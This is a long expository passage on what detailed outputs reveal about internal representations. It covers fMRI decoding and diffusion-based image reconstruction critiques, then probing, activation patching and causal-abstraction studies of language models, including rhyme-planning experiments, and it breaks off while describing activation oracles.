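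IIT also predicts how changes in connections affect experience, even where activity stays much the same. Grasso and colleagues predict that repeatedly activating neighbouring places in the visual field together should distort how far apart they look. They also predict that damage to part of the cortical map should warp the space around the blind region, not just leave a blank. INTREPID, an *adversarial collaboration* in which supporters of competing theories agree on tests in advance, is examining this prediction. IIT also implies that neurons that are silent but able to fire should affect experience differently from neurons that experimenters have made unable to fire. A theory on which only activity matters gives no reason to expect this difference, because neither group fires.

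IIT gives no obvious reason to expect warping at the blind spot, because the part of the cortex that maps it is intact and receives signals from the other eye. Tripathy and colleagues (1995) asked people to compare the length of a bar that crossed one eye's blind spot with a bar in the matching place in the other eye's view, and found little or no distortion. This result therefore does not count against IIT.

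Structuralism is harder to refute, because researchers can choose among many ways of measuring how close two neural states are, and one of them may match people's judgements of similarity by chance. A fair test would choose the measure using one set of walls, then use the same measure to predict which walls in a new set people will find alike. Even if the prediction succeeded, we would still not know how many parts each state has.

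The most direct test of Barkasi and Openshaw's view would be to reproduce Sam's brain activity with no pool table in front of him. If he then seemed to see ten balls, it would be hard to deny that the activity could stand in for the balls. If he did not, the result would count against the view that the right brain activity is enough for the experience. Nobody can yet reproduce a person's brain activity precisely enough for this test.

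## Reading contents and pictures out of brain activity

Researchers can record some of a person's brain activity and often work out from it what she was looking at. This gives them a new way to make the mistake Dennett described, which was to infer detail in the brain from a person's report of a detailed experience. A computer can make a detailed picture from her brain scan, and researchers may take the detail in the picture as evidence of detail in her brain.

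### Training a decoder

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains decoding with an imaginary experiment. People look at stripes with one of two tilts while their brains are scanned with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and so tracks neural activity only indirectly. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called *voxels*, typically more than two millimetres on each side, and records a value for each one. The researchers pick a region, such as V1, and list the values of its voxels for every trial.

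They then give most of the trials to a computer, along with the correct tilts, and it finds a rule that separates the two kinds of list. The rule is usually a weighted sum of the voxels. With only two voxels, for example, left-tilted stripes might produce the pairs (6, 4) and (9, 7), and right-tilted stripes (4, 6) and (7, 9). Neither voxel is enough by itself, and the average doesn't help because it is 5 or 8 for either tilt. But the first value minus the second is 2 for every left tilt and −2 for every right tilt. If a trial that the researchers held back gives (8, 5), the difference is 3, so the decoder's answer is "left". The researchers repeat the procedure, holding back different trials each time. If the answers are right more often than chance, the recorded activity carries information about the tilt.

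### What a successful decoder shows

Many neuroscientists also take successful decoding as strong evidence that the activity represents the tilt. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and think it is false. The argument for the dictum is that a neuron can add up weighted signals from other neurons, so a decoder that does only this should find only what the brain could read. Ritchie and colleagues reply that such a decoder will use any difference it can find in the recording, whether or not the brain uses it.

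Researchers know from other evidence that V1 has neurons that respond to different tilts, and they can decode tilt from V1, but they disagree about what the decoder relies on. The neurons sit in columns too narrow for a scanner to separate. The decoder may use slight imbalances in the columns that each voxel happens to cover, larger biases across V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patterns. Comparing decoding accuracy across regions can also mislead. In one study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT, although most cells in MT respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do.

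The information a decoder uses may sometimes not concern the stimulus. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, describes a problem with decoding 40 categories of picture from electrical recordings at the scalp. If experimenters show all the pictures from one category together, slow drifts in the recording correlate with the categories, and a decoder can succeed by identifying the drift. When other researchers showed the pictures in rapid alternation, accuracy fell to chance.

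*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends a closer link between decoding and representation. Against Egan, who treats content as a gloss, it argues that what the system itself encodes and decodes can fix the content of a state, whatever the researcher's interests. Its main example is Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition. It argues that a change in what the states in that study represented would change how, or how well, the system recognised faces.

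This helps an experimenter only if she has evidence that her decoder and the brain use the same information. Ritchie and colleagues look for that evidence in behaviour. In one experiment, researchers could decode a shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. Decoding from the later area worked only on trials where people answered correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on activity there. In other experiments, people categorised a picture faster when the activity it caused lay further from the decoder's boundary between categories, as a standard model of decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues find the second kind of result more persuasive, because activity can correlate with behaviour even if the brain must convert the information in that activity into another format before using it.

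A decoder's output also doesn't reveal the format of the activity. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which decoding based on the decimal features of numbers worked even though the simulated representation was binary. The same thing can happen with just three neurons that store the numbers from 0 to 7 in binary, so that 5 is on, off, on. A decoder that multiplies the three signals by 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results returns the single quantity 5, although no neuron has a graded signal for quantity.

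The same thing can happen with pictures. Suppose the visitor's brain had one value for the whole wall, 1 for Marilyns and 0 for Elvises. Researchers could train a decoder to predict each of the 16 million pixels in a photograph of the wall. For each pixel, it would learn the average value on Elvis walls and the amount to add for Marilyns. Given a new scan of someone looking at a Marilyn wall, it would produce a picture of hundreds of Marilyns from that one number.

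### From a scan to a photograph

Some reconstruction methods decode each part of a picture separately from brain activity. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, describe an early method by Miyawaki and colleagues for black and white patterns on a 10 by 10 grid. Separate decoders predicted the contrast in each small part of the pattern, and a program combined their predictions. After training on 400 random patterns out of a possible 2¹⁰⁰, the method could reconstruct new ones, including crosses and letters. The reconstructions were crude, but each part depended on the brain scan.

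Recent systems produce pictures much more like photographs. They use an image generator, a program that turns a code (a list of numbers) into a picture. The codes often come from CLIP, a neural network that gives similar codes to a photograph of a clock tower and the words "a clock tower". Researchers show a person thousands of photographs in the scanner and train a *translator* to predict each photograph's code from her brain activity. For a new scan, the translator predicts a code and the generator turns it into a picture. The generator is usually a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the code remains.

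Suppose the person looks at a photograph of a clock tower, and the translator recovers only "clock tower, left side". If it chose from 40 subjects and three positions, that is one of 120 possibilities, or less than seven bits of information. The generator still has to produce a colour for every pixel, so the picture has bricks, clouds and a clock with its hands at ten past four. Such details are common in the generator's training photographs, but none of these came from the scan. If the researchers run the generator again with different noise, the clock may show half past eight.

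Some of the added details will be correct. Many clock towers are made of brick, so the bricks in the picture may well match those in the photograph, but the match does not show that the system read them from the brain. The wrong time on the clock doesn't show that the person's brain lacked information about the hands. That information could have been in her brain, or even in the scan, without reaching the code.

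### Pictures outside the training set

Shirakawa and colleagues tested two such systems, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both groups used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the photographs fell into only about 40 clusters, most of them easy to sum up in a word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs came from the same clusters as the training photographs and often had nearly the same layout.

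The critics then tried the systems on a different set of scans, whose test images were simple geometric shapes and photographs from categories absent from training. The systems still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less, and even the plain shapes came out as realistic pictures of something else. This second set had only about 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in the first, so a shortage of training data might explain part of the failure. But an older method called iCNN, from the critics' own Kyoto laboratory, gave recognisable results on both sets.

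In another test, Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and checked which cluster was closest to the codes predicted for the skiing pictures. By chance, it would be the correct cluster 2.5 per cent of the time. For many clusters it never was, because the predictions moved towards clusters that were still in the training data.

The mathematics of the translator helps to explain this. In ordinary linear regression, and in the common variant called ridge regression, the predicted code is always a weighted sum of the codes in the training set:

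predicted code = *m*₁ × code₁ + *m*₂ × code₂ + … + *m*ₙ × codeₙ

The new scan determines only the weights *m*. Suppose a code has three numbers, and the training set contains only giraffes, with the code (1, 0, 0), and birds, with the code (0, 1, 0). The third number in any weighted sum of these codes is zero, so no scan can produce the code for a bicycle, (0, 0, 1). Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. A more varied training set can fix it. In their simulations, the number of training clusters needed to predict a new cluster rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions in the code.

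A common way of scoring reconstructions can hide the problem. In a pairwise test, the researcher checks whether a reconstruction is more like the right image than like another image from the test set. Suppose the images fall equally into *k* categories, and the system is at chance within a category but picks correctly between categories with probability *q*. Its expected score is then 0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*. With two categories and *q* = 1, this is 75 per cent. With 40 categories it is 98.75 per cent, even though the system still cannot tell apart two images in the same category, such as two pictures of giraffes.

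Takagi and Nishimoto had produced five pictures for each scan and displayed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues tried this with scrambled brain data. They shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, which should have destroyed any link between a scan and its image, but by generating five pictures and choosing the best, they could still find convincing examples. Brain-Diffuser had not selected pictures in this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto used a fairer procedure in a later report, displaying three of every five pictures, chosen at random.

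Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that the realistic pictures are largely a mixture of classification and "hallucination", meaning plausible detail that the generator adds. They studied only two recent systems in depth, using one person's data from each collection, so they haven't shown that every diffusion-based system works like this. They also don't deny that classification can be useful. But treating the bricks and clock hands as findings about the brain requires a different kind of evidence from the evidence originally given for these systems.

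### Fifty numbers in place of a scan

In *BrainBits* (2024), Mayo, Wang and their colleagues tested how much of a scan these methods need. They passed the data for each image through a bottleneck that gave the rest of the system only a short list of numbers computed from the voxels. Brain-Diffuser normally starts from about 14,000 voxels. With 50 numbers, it kept most of its performance, and on one measure all of it.

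| Measure of similarity | Score with no brain data | Score with perfect codes | Share of normal performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (overall resemblance) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75 per cent |
| CLIP (mainly subject matter) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95 per cent |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100 per cent |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89 per cent |

Mayo and colleagues got the scores in the second column by training and running the system on random numbers instead of scans. They got the scores in the third column by giving the generator the codes of the original photographs. The SSIM scores in these two columns are close, so a high SSIM score is weak evidence of how much information the system took from the brain.

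The 50 numbers also overlapped, and about 16 independent dimensions accounted for nearly all their variation. Still, the scan contributed some visual detail beyond a category label. Even very small bottlenecks preserved information about brightness, contrast and edge strength, while information about the main object's category kept improving as the bottleneck grew. The experiment measures what one method uses, so it cannot show that the visual cortex itself has only 50 numbers' worth of information about a photograph.

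### Replies and recent results

People who build these systems have accepted part of the criticism. *Neurons++* (2026), which presents a system for reconstructing images and video, says that diffusion models can add plausible detail when the evidence from the brain is weak. Its tests include altering the scan data and removing or amplifying signals from particular brain areas to see how the output changes. In *Brain-Grasp*, Moradi, Moradi and colleagues (2026) say that preserving the structure of objects is still a fundamental challenge, and they try to recover the position of the main objects before the generator starts.

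*Seeing Through the Brain (2025)* claims that accurate reconstruction is possible with text alone as the intermediate step, and that fMRI signals match the codes of a language model more closely than those of a vision model. Shirakawa and colleagues take almost the opposite position. They think that text codes are insufficient for reconstruction and that pictures made from them only illustrate the meaning a decoder has found. A long enough text could specify a good deal about a photograph, but the generator has to supply whatever the text leaves out, such as the pattern of the bricks, even when the result looks accurate.

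Recent scores are high when people judge the pictures. Zhang and colleagues compiled results from two reports in which people chose between two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The MindEye2 system scored 90.56 per cent for complex scenes that participants were looking at, and 64.83 per cent when they recalled the scenes. For simple shapes, it scored 75.54 per cent during viewing and 50.21 per cent during recall, which is no better than guessing.

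A newer system, MIRAGE, almost matched the best score for seen images and lost only 5.9 points on imagined ones. Its test was also fairer, because the wrong options were generated from random brain patterns and so had the same realistic style as the right ones. Even so, when the images were imagined rather than seen, MIRAGE kept 83 per cent of its advantage over chance in human judgements but only 47 per cent of its pixel correlation. This would be expected if the scan preserves the subject of a remembered picture better than its exact layout, though human judges respond to more than the subject.

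Another method raised the score for imagined photographs from 50.4 to 75.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report an objection from *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research (2025)* that the scoring was partly circular, because each method had its own weighted measure of similarity.

Decoding what someone is trying to imagine also doesn't establish that they experience a mental picture. People with *aphantasia* cannot voluntarily form mental pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used activity in V1 to decode what such people were trying to imagine, and did so as well as they did for other people. In the other participants, the patterns matched those for seeing the same things, but in the aphantasic participants they did not. If a researcher turned the aphantasic participants' activity into a photograph, it would show something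 they say they never pictured.

### Details that a scan misses

An experimenter can make the opposite mistake if she fails to decode a detail and concludes that the brain does not represent it. A voxel contains many neurons, and differences in how they respond to two faces can cancel out. Suppose one voxel has 1,000 neurons that prefer Marilyn and 1,000 that prefer Elvis. Each fires 20 times a second for its preferred face and 5 times for the other. Whichever face the person sees, the total is 1,000 × 20 + 1,000 × 5 = 25,000 spikes a second, so a measure of the total cannot distinguish the faces even though every neuron fires at a different rate for each.

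Ritchie and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. Both methods showed which way a face was turned. In the areas furthest forward, single neurons carried strong information about whose face it was, but the scans did not reveal it. A different decoder might have succeeded with the same scans, since this one used a weighted sum, which may not suit the brain's code.

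Researchers often average the activity from several showings of a test image before reconstructing it. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes anything that differed between showings, so the result is not the state the person's brain was in during any one of them. Blurred or inaccurate reconstructions of an imagined tiger would therefore not support Dennett's early claim that the tiger has no definite number of stripes.

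### Separating what was read from what was added

Researchers can first feed the generator the code of the original photograph, as if the translator had worked perfectly. Shirakawa and colleagues call this a *recovery check*. If the clock in the resulting picture still shows the wrong time, the code does not carry the position of the hands, and no improvement in brain scanning could let the system recover it. In their check, the two recent systems produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals. The part of Brain-Diffuser that produces a rough first image also recovered the photographs well, so the loss came mainly from the later stage, which uses the CLIP codes.

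The scan also has to make a difference to the score. Researchers can test this by running the whole system on shuffled or random data, with the same rules for choosing pictures, and subtracting that score from the real one. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter version that replaces a scan with one from the same category. If the system does as well with a scan of somebody looking at another clock tower, it has read little beyond "clock tower" from the original scan. They present their measure as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated. They also list ten things that studies of imagined pictures should report. None of the ten published studies they examined reported all of these in a form that readers could fully check.

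Testing a system on whole categories kept out of its training data shows whether it can do more than sort scans into familiar kinds. Geometric shapes and other artificial images are useful for this, because a generator trained on photographs is unlikely to add the right details to them on its own. Images that have never been on the internet are better still, since the generator's training data may include public test photographs.

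None of these controls tests a particular detail, such as the clock hands. To do that, a researcher could make twelve copies of a photograph that differ only in the hour on the clock, show them in random order, and check whether the hour in the reconstruction matches the hour in the photograph. Guessing would be right one time in twelve. The bricks and clouds would be the same in every copy, so the system could not use them to work out the hour.

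She could do the same with the wallpaper by adding a moustache to one distant portrait on some trials but not others. If the moustache appeared in the reconstructions only when it was on the wall, the scan must have carried information about it, though perhaps only as a single entry.

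## What a detailed output shows about an artificial network

A short program can print the visitor's wallpaper by sending one stored portrait to the printer 400 times. Another program could print 400 separately stored portraits. As with the two files compared earlier, nobody could tell from the printed wallpaper which program produced it.

An engineer could find out by altering one pixel in the memory before printing starts. The short program would print the alteration 400 times, and the other would print it once. This kind of experiment is much easier on a computer than on a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers can often record and change any part of an artificial network, and that the main limit is how much computation their tools require.

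### A description written one word at a time

A *language model* is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose a language model describes a room, mentioning a desk in the first sentence and a blue mug with a chipped handle in the last. The network need not have represented the mug when it produced the word "desk". After the words "On the desk stood a", it might give "lamp" a probability of 40 per cent and "mug" 35 per cent, and the program may then draw one at random. The network's earlier state could not have settled the result, because the draw had not yet happened. With 20 such choices between two equally likely details, the same opening could lead to about a million (2²⁰) different rooms.

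Once the network has written "mug", later steps can stay consistent with that detail because the network processes all the text so far, much as a novelist can look up the colour of her hero's eyes in an earlier chapter. A long and consistent description is therefore poor evidence that the network's activations contained a detailed representation of the room at the start.

Some details may still be settled early. If nearly every description that continued from the word "desk" included the mug, then the text and the network together already made the mug likely at that point. Even this would not show that the network represented a mug in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone can predict its output many steps ahead, but the model only has to add two each time.

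### A rhyme chosen before its line

The best-known evidence that a language model can represent a word before writing it comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed and made sense.

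To look inside the original network, researchers trained a more readable one to stand in for parts of it. The replacement has 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention elsewhere in the text had no effect. In 25 other poems, they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The words leading up to it also changed. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit the path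 of a lone white rabbit.

In these experiments, as in Dennett's test by effects, a detail counts as present only if something depends on it. The injections alone would show only that such a state can control a line. The suppression experiment shows that the model's own state helped control this line. But that state included two candidates for the last word, not a finished line. The words before the last one may not have been settled, so even here the output was more detailed than the plan the experiments revealed.

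In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which other researchers cannot examine. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

### What a successful probe leaves open

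Training a probe takes much less computation than training a network of 30 million features. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, or several such sums if there are several possible answers. Researchers train and test it as they would a brain decoder.

As with a decoder, a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. A flexible probe can also learn the answers itself. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Suppose one probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97 per cent accuracy and random labels with 92 per cent, while a simpler probe scores 94 and 70. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the network, despite its lower accuracy,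 because it scores 24 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, compared with 5 points for the other probe.

Studies of the board game Othello show how hard it can be to interpret a probe that passes such checks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, then used nonlinear probes to identify from its activations which pieces were on which squares. Linear probes did poorly at distinguishing black pieces from white. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes did well at distinguishing the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. They could also change which moves the network predicted by changing its activations along the directions these probes had found.

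This is good evidence that the network uses information about the squares, but later work raises doubts about whether it relies on a complete board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took networks that almost always predicted legal moves and trained them further to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. Other researchers had concluded in 2024 that an Othello network used a "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, rather than one coherent model of the game.

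However, training on moves gave the networks some information about the board that was useful for other tasks. After further training, one network identified which colour had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network of the same design without the earlier training on moves.

### Rhyme information that has no effect

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and interventions on the same models, which came from three open families and had up to 70 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training). In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

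They then used *activation patching*, replacing the activations at the line break with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. In the model Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases. In the largest models of the other two families, the replacement had almost no effect, although the probes had worked there too. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those models. They apparently get the rhyme directly from that word and don't use the rhyme information at the line break. The 63 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of poems, but the contrast between the models is clear.

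Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models and concluded, more generously, that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with one billion parameters. When they changed the activations at one position before the second line, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. But they often made the change at the last word of the first line. This may only alter which word the model has to rhyme with, much as a person who misheard the first line would end the second differently. That would not show that the model had chosen an ending in advance.

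Their other evidence deals with this problem better. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, hid the first line of each couplet, and had the models finish the second lines again. The new last word had the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on models from the Qwen-3 family and found little sign that the models shape a line to suit its rhyme. Larger models changed their rhyme when the experimenters changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. But the words a model wrote with the changed features made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The two results are compatible if models prepare for a rhyme only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features that do this, such as one for "night" that was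 active before the model wrote "in the night".

Tests on five Qwen-3 models showed clearer planning over a very short distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Features for the coming noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely where the model had failed.

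### From one intervention to an algorithm

A successful intervention shows that the output depends on a state, but not what the network does with it. To test a claim about how a network works, researchers can compare it with an algorithm that has its own intermediate steps. They match groups of units in the network to those steps and check whether changing the units has the effect that the algorithm predicts. If it does for every intervention under consideration, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues express the condition as

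*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is a change to the network. The function *τ* translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm, and *ω* translates the change. We therefore get the same answer whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues use a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if the two checks give the same result. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, only the first pair matches, so the output is "no". For 1, 0, 1, 1, only the last pair matches, so the output is also "no". A researcher can then run the network on 0, 0, 1, 0 but replace the values of the units for the first check with their values from 1, 0, 1, 1.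 If the network follows the algorithm, both checks now give "no match", so the output should switch to "yes". There would be no particular reason to expect a network that had memorised the right answer for each input to pass this test.

Whether a network passes this test depends on how researchers match units to steps, and with very permissive matching they can find almost any algorithm in a network. Geiger and colleagues describe a system in which one part records whether the first pair matches, another records only the final answer, and no part is devoted to the last pair. A researcher can still work out whether the last pair matches, because it matches exactly when the two parts agree. If she counts that agreement as a variable, she can redescribe the system as one that checks both pairs. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose matching rules can lead to too many claims about what a system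 represents.

The same problem would arise with the wallpaper. A researcher could define 400 variables, each computed from the single stored portrait and one position on the wall, and claim to have found 400 portraits in the short program. But she could not change one portrait without changing the rest unless she also changed the printing instructions. For a test to be useful, researchers have to specify in advance which changes should be possible separately.

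### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested whether accurate predictions show that a network has learned the underlying law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

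They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The network's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted the predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

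The comparison was not quite fair, because the comparison method received each planet's mass directly, while the network could not have worked it out from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training. The missing masses were less of a problem in other tests. When they rescaled the forces within each solar system so that only their relative sizes counted, the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths, and again got a wrong formula.

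A more serious limit is that these tests measure how a network generalises when it learns a new task. Failure suggests that Newton's law does not guide that learning, but information about force might still be in the original activations. A network also does not need the law to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise identify the ellipse and predict later positions along it.

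In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that networks can do this. They first identified a problem with the original design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes to predict forces or the parameters of the ellipse. The table gives the share of variation that the best probes explained.

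| Past positions available | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9 per cent | about 90 per cent |
| 100 | about 90 per cent | about 99.8 per cent |

The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, although forces were harder to read from its activations. Someone who took accurate predictions as a sign of Newton's law would therefore have picked the wrong network.

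Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that either network uses the quantities they decoded. Suppose, for example, that a body moves along a line through positions 10, 12 and 13 at equal time intervals. It moves 2 units and then 1, so its velocity changes by −1, and for a body of known mass this change gives the approximate force. Activations that carry the last two positions and the predicted next one therefore also carry information about force, even if the network did not use force to make the prediction. To test whether it did, researchers would have to change the supposed force in the activations and check whether the planet's predicted path bends as it should under Newton's law.

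### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can produce the same picture and still be organised very differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the software made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with the usual method, *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce error. They continued until the networks drew almost the same pictures as the Picbreeder ones.

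In the Picbreeder networks, single parameters often controlled meaningful parts of a picture. Changing one could open and close the skull's mouth, for example. In the conventionally trained networks, changing parameters tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles in separate pieces what it could handle as one. For instance, it might draw the two halves of a symmetrical face separately instead of using one rule for both. It is entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others.

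Critics can reply that training a network to draw one fixed skull does not reward keeping the skull's mouth movable, whereas the Picbreeder networks came from a long history of selection in which variations mattered. It is also unclear whether the result applies to large language models, which are trained on enormous numbers of different texts, and Kumar and colleagues offer that extension as a hypothesis. But one pair of networks that produce the same picture in different ways is enough to support the narrower claim that a picture need not reveal how a network produces it.

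Other researchers argue, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Their evidence comes from comparing which inputs produce similar activations in different networks. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 reply by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks are also more likely to match by chance. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although some local similarities remained.

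### Features that are easy to overlook

Researchers often look for the patterns that account for most of the variation in a network's activations. In *Representation Biases* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue that this can give a misleading view of what the network does. They discuss networks that learn to compute two features equally well: a simple one, such as whether one particular input is on, and a complex one, which might depend on a combination of several inputs. Even when both matter equally for the output, the simple feature tends to account for much more of the variation in the activations.

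An analysis that keeps only the largest patterns may therefore miss the complex feature. It may also make two networks look alike because they share simple features, even if their complex ones differ. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer's internal states look unrelated to the data, but the decrypted result is correct.

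The experiments behind this argument used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show how large the bias is in a commercial language model. The bias also affects how strongly features appear, so a probe trained specifically on a complex feature might still find it. But a researcher has to think of a feature before she can train a probe for it, and she is more likely to think of simple ones.

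### Details spread over many units

It is also a mistake to conclude that a network does not represent a detail just because researchers find no unit for it. Mallory points out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a language model can represent a feature as a *direction*, a pattern of values spread over many units. Suppose each of 100 units becomes more active by 0.2 on average when the text is about a chipped mug, while unrelated influences make each one vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If half the texts are about chipped mugs, someone who looked at a single unit would guess right about 54 per cent of the time. The total over all 100 units would rise by 20 on average, but its unrelated variation would have a standard deviation of only 10, so someone who used the total would guess right about 84 per cent of the time.

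In the small network of Geiger and colleagues, for example, two units together check whether the first pair of inputs match. One is active only if the first input is larger than the second, and the other only if it is smaller, so the inputs match when both units are inactive. One inactive unit is not enough to establish a match, because each unit is also inactive for one kind of mismatch.

Interventions can miss distributed information too. Ma and Rui looked for the components that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B by testing *attention heads*, which move information from one place in the text to another. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect on the rhyme, and replacing the outputs of the three likeliest heads together had almost none. Replacing five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of cases, and a more selective version of the experiment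 raised this to 57 per cent. A researcher who tested heads only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Mallory argues that language models probably have several formats and several kinds of vehicle. Some content may lie in the relation between two sets of activations rather than in either set, since attention heads compare activations from different places in a text. On Mallory's view, such a relation represents something only if some operation in the network uses it. A network also stores information in its weights, the parameters that determine how strongly one unit affects another. A model may be able to describe Marilyn Monroe's hair when asked, even if its activations contain nothing about her hair while it processes a text about wallpaper.

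A search can also fail because the tool is too limited. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the model may not have planned the other poems, or their 30 million features may not have included the words it planned.

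## Descriptions of a network's states in words

A probe predicts only the property a researcher trained it to predict, and its output is a number or a category. Researchers can also get whole sentences about a language model's activations, either by training a second model to describe them or by asking the model itself what is going on inside it. Both methods produce fluent text that can include any amount of detail, so a reader can easily mistake details that came from somewhere else for details in the activations.

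### How a describing model works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They first run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. They then write a prompt for the describer, with one placeholder for each recorded vector, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. While the describer processes the prompt, they add each recorded vector to its activation at the matching placeholder:

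*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

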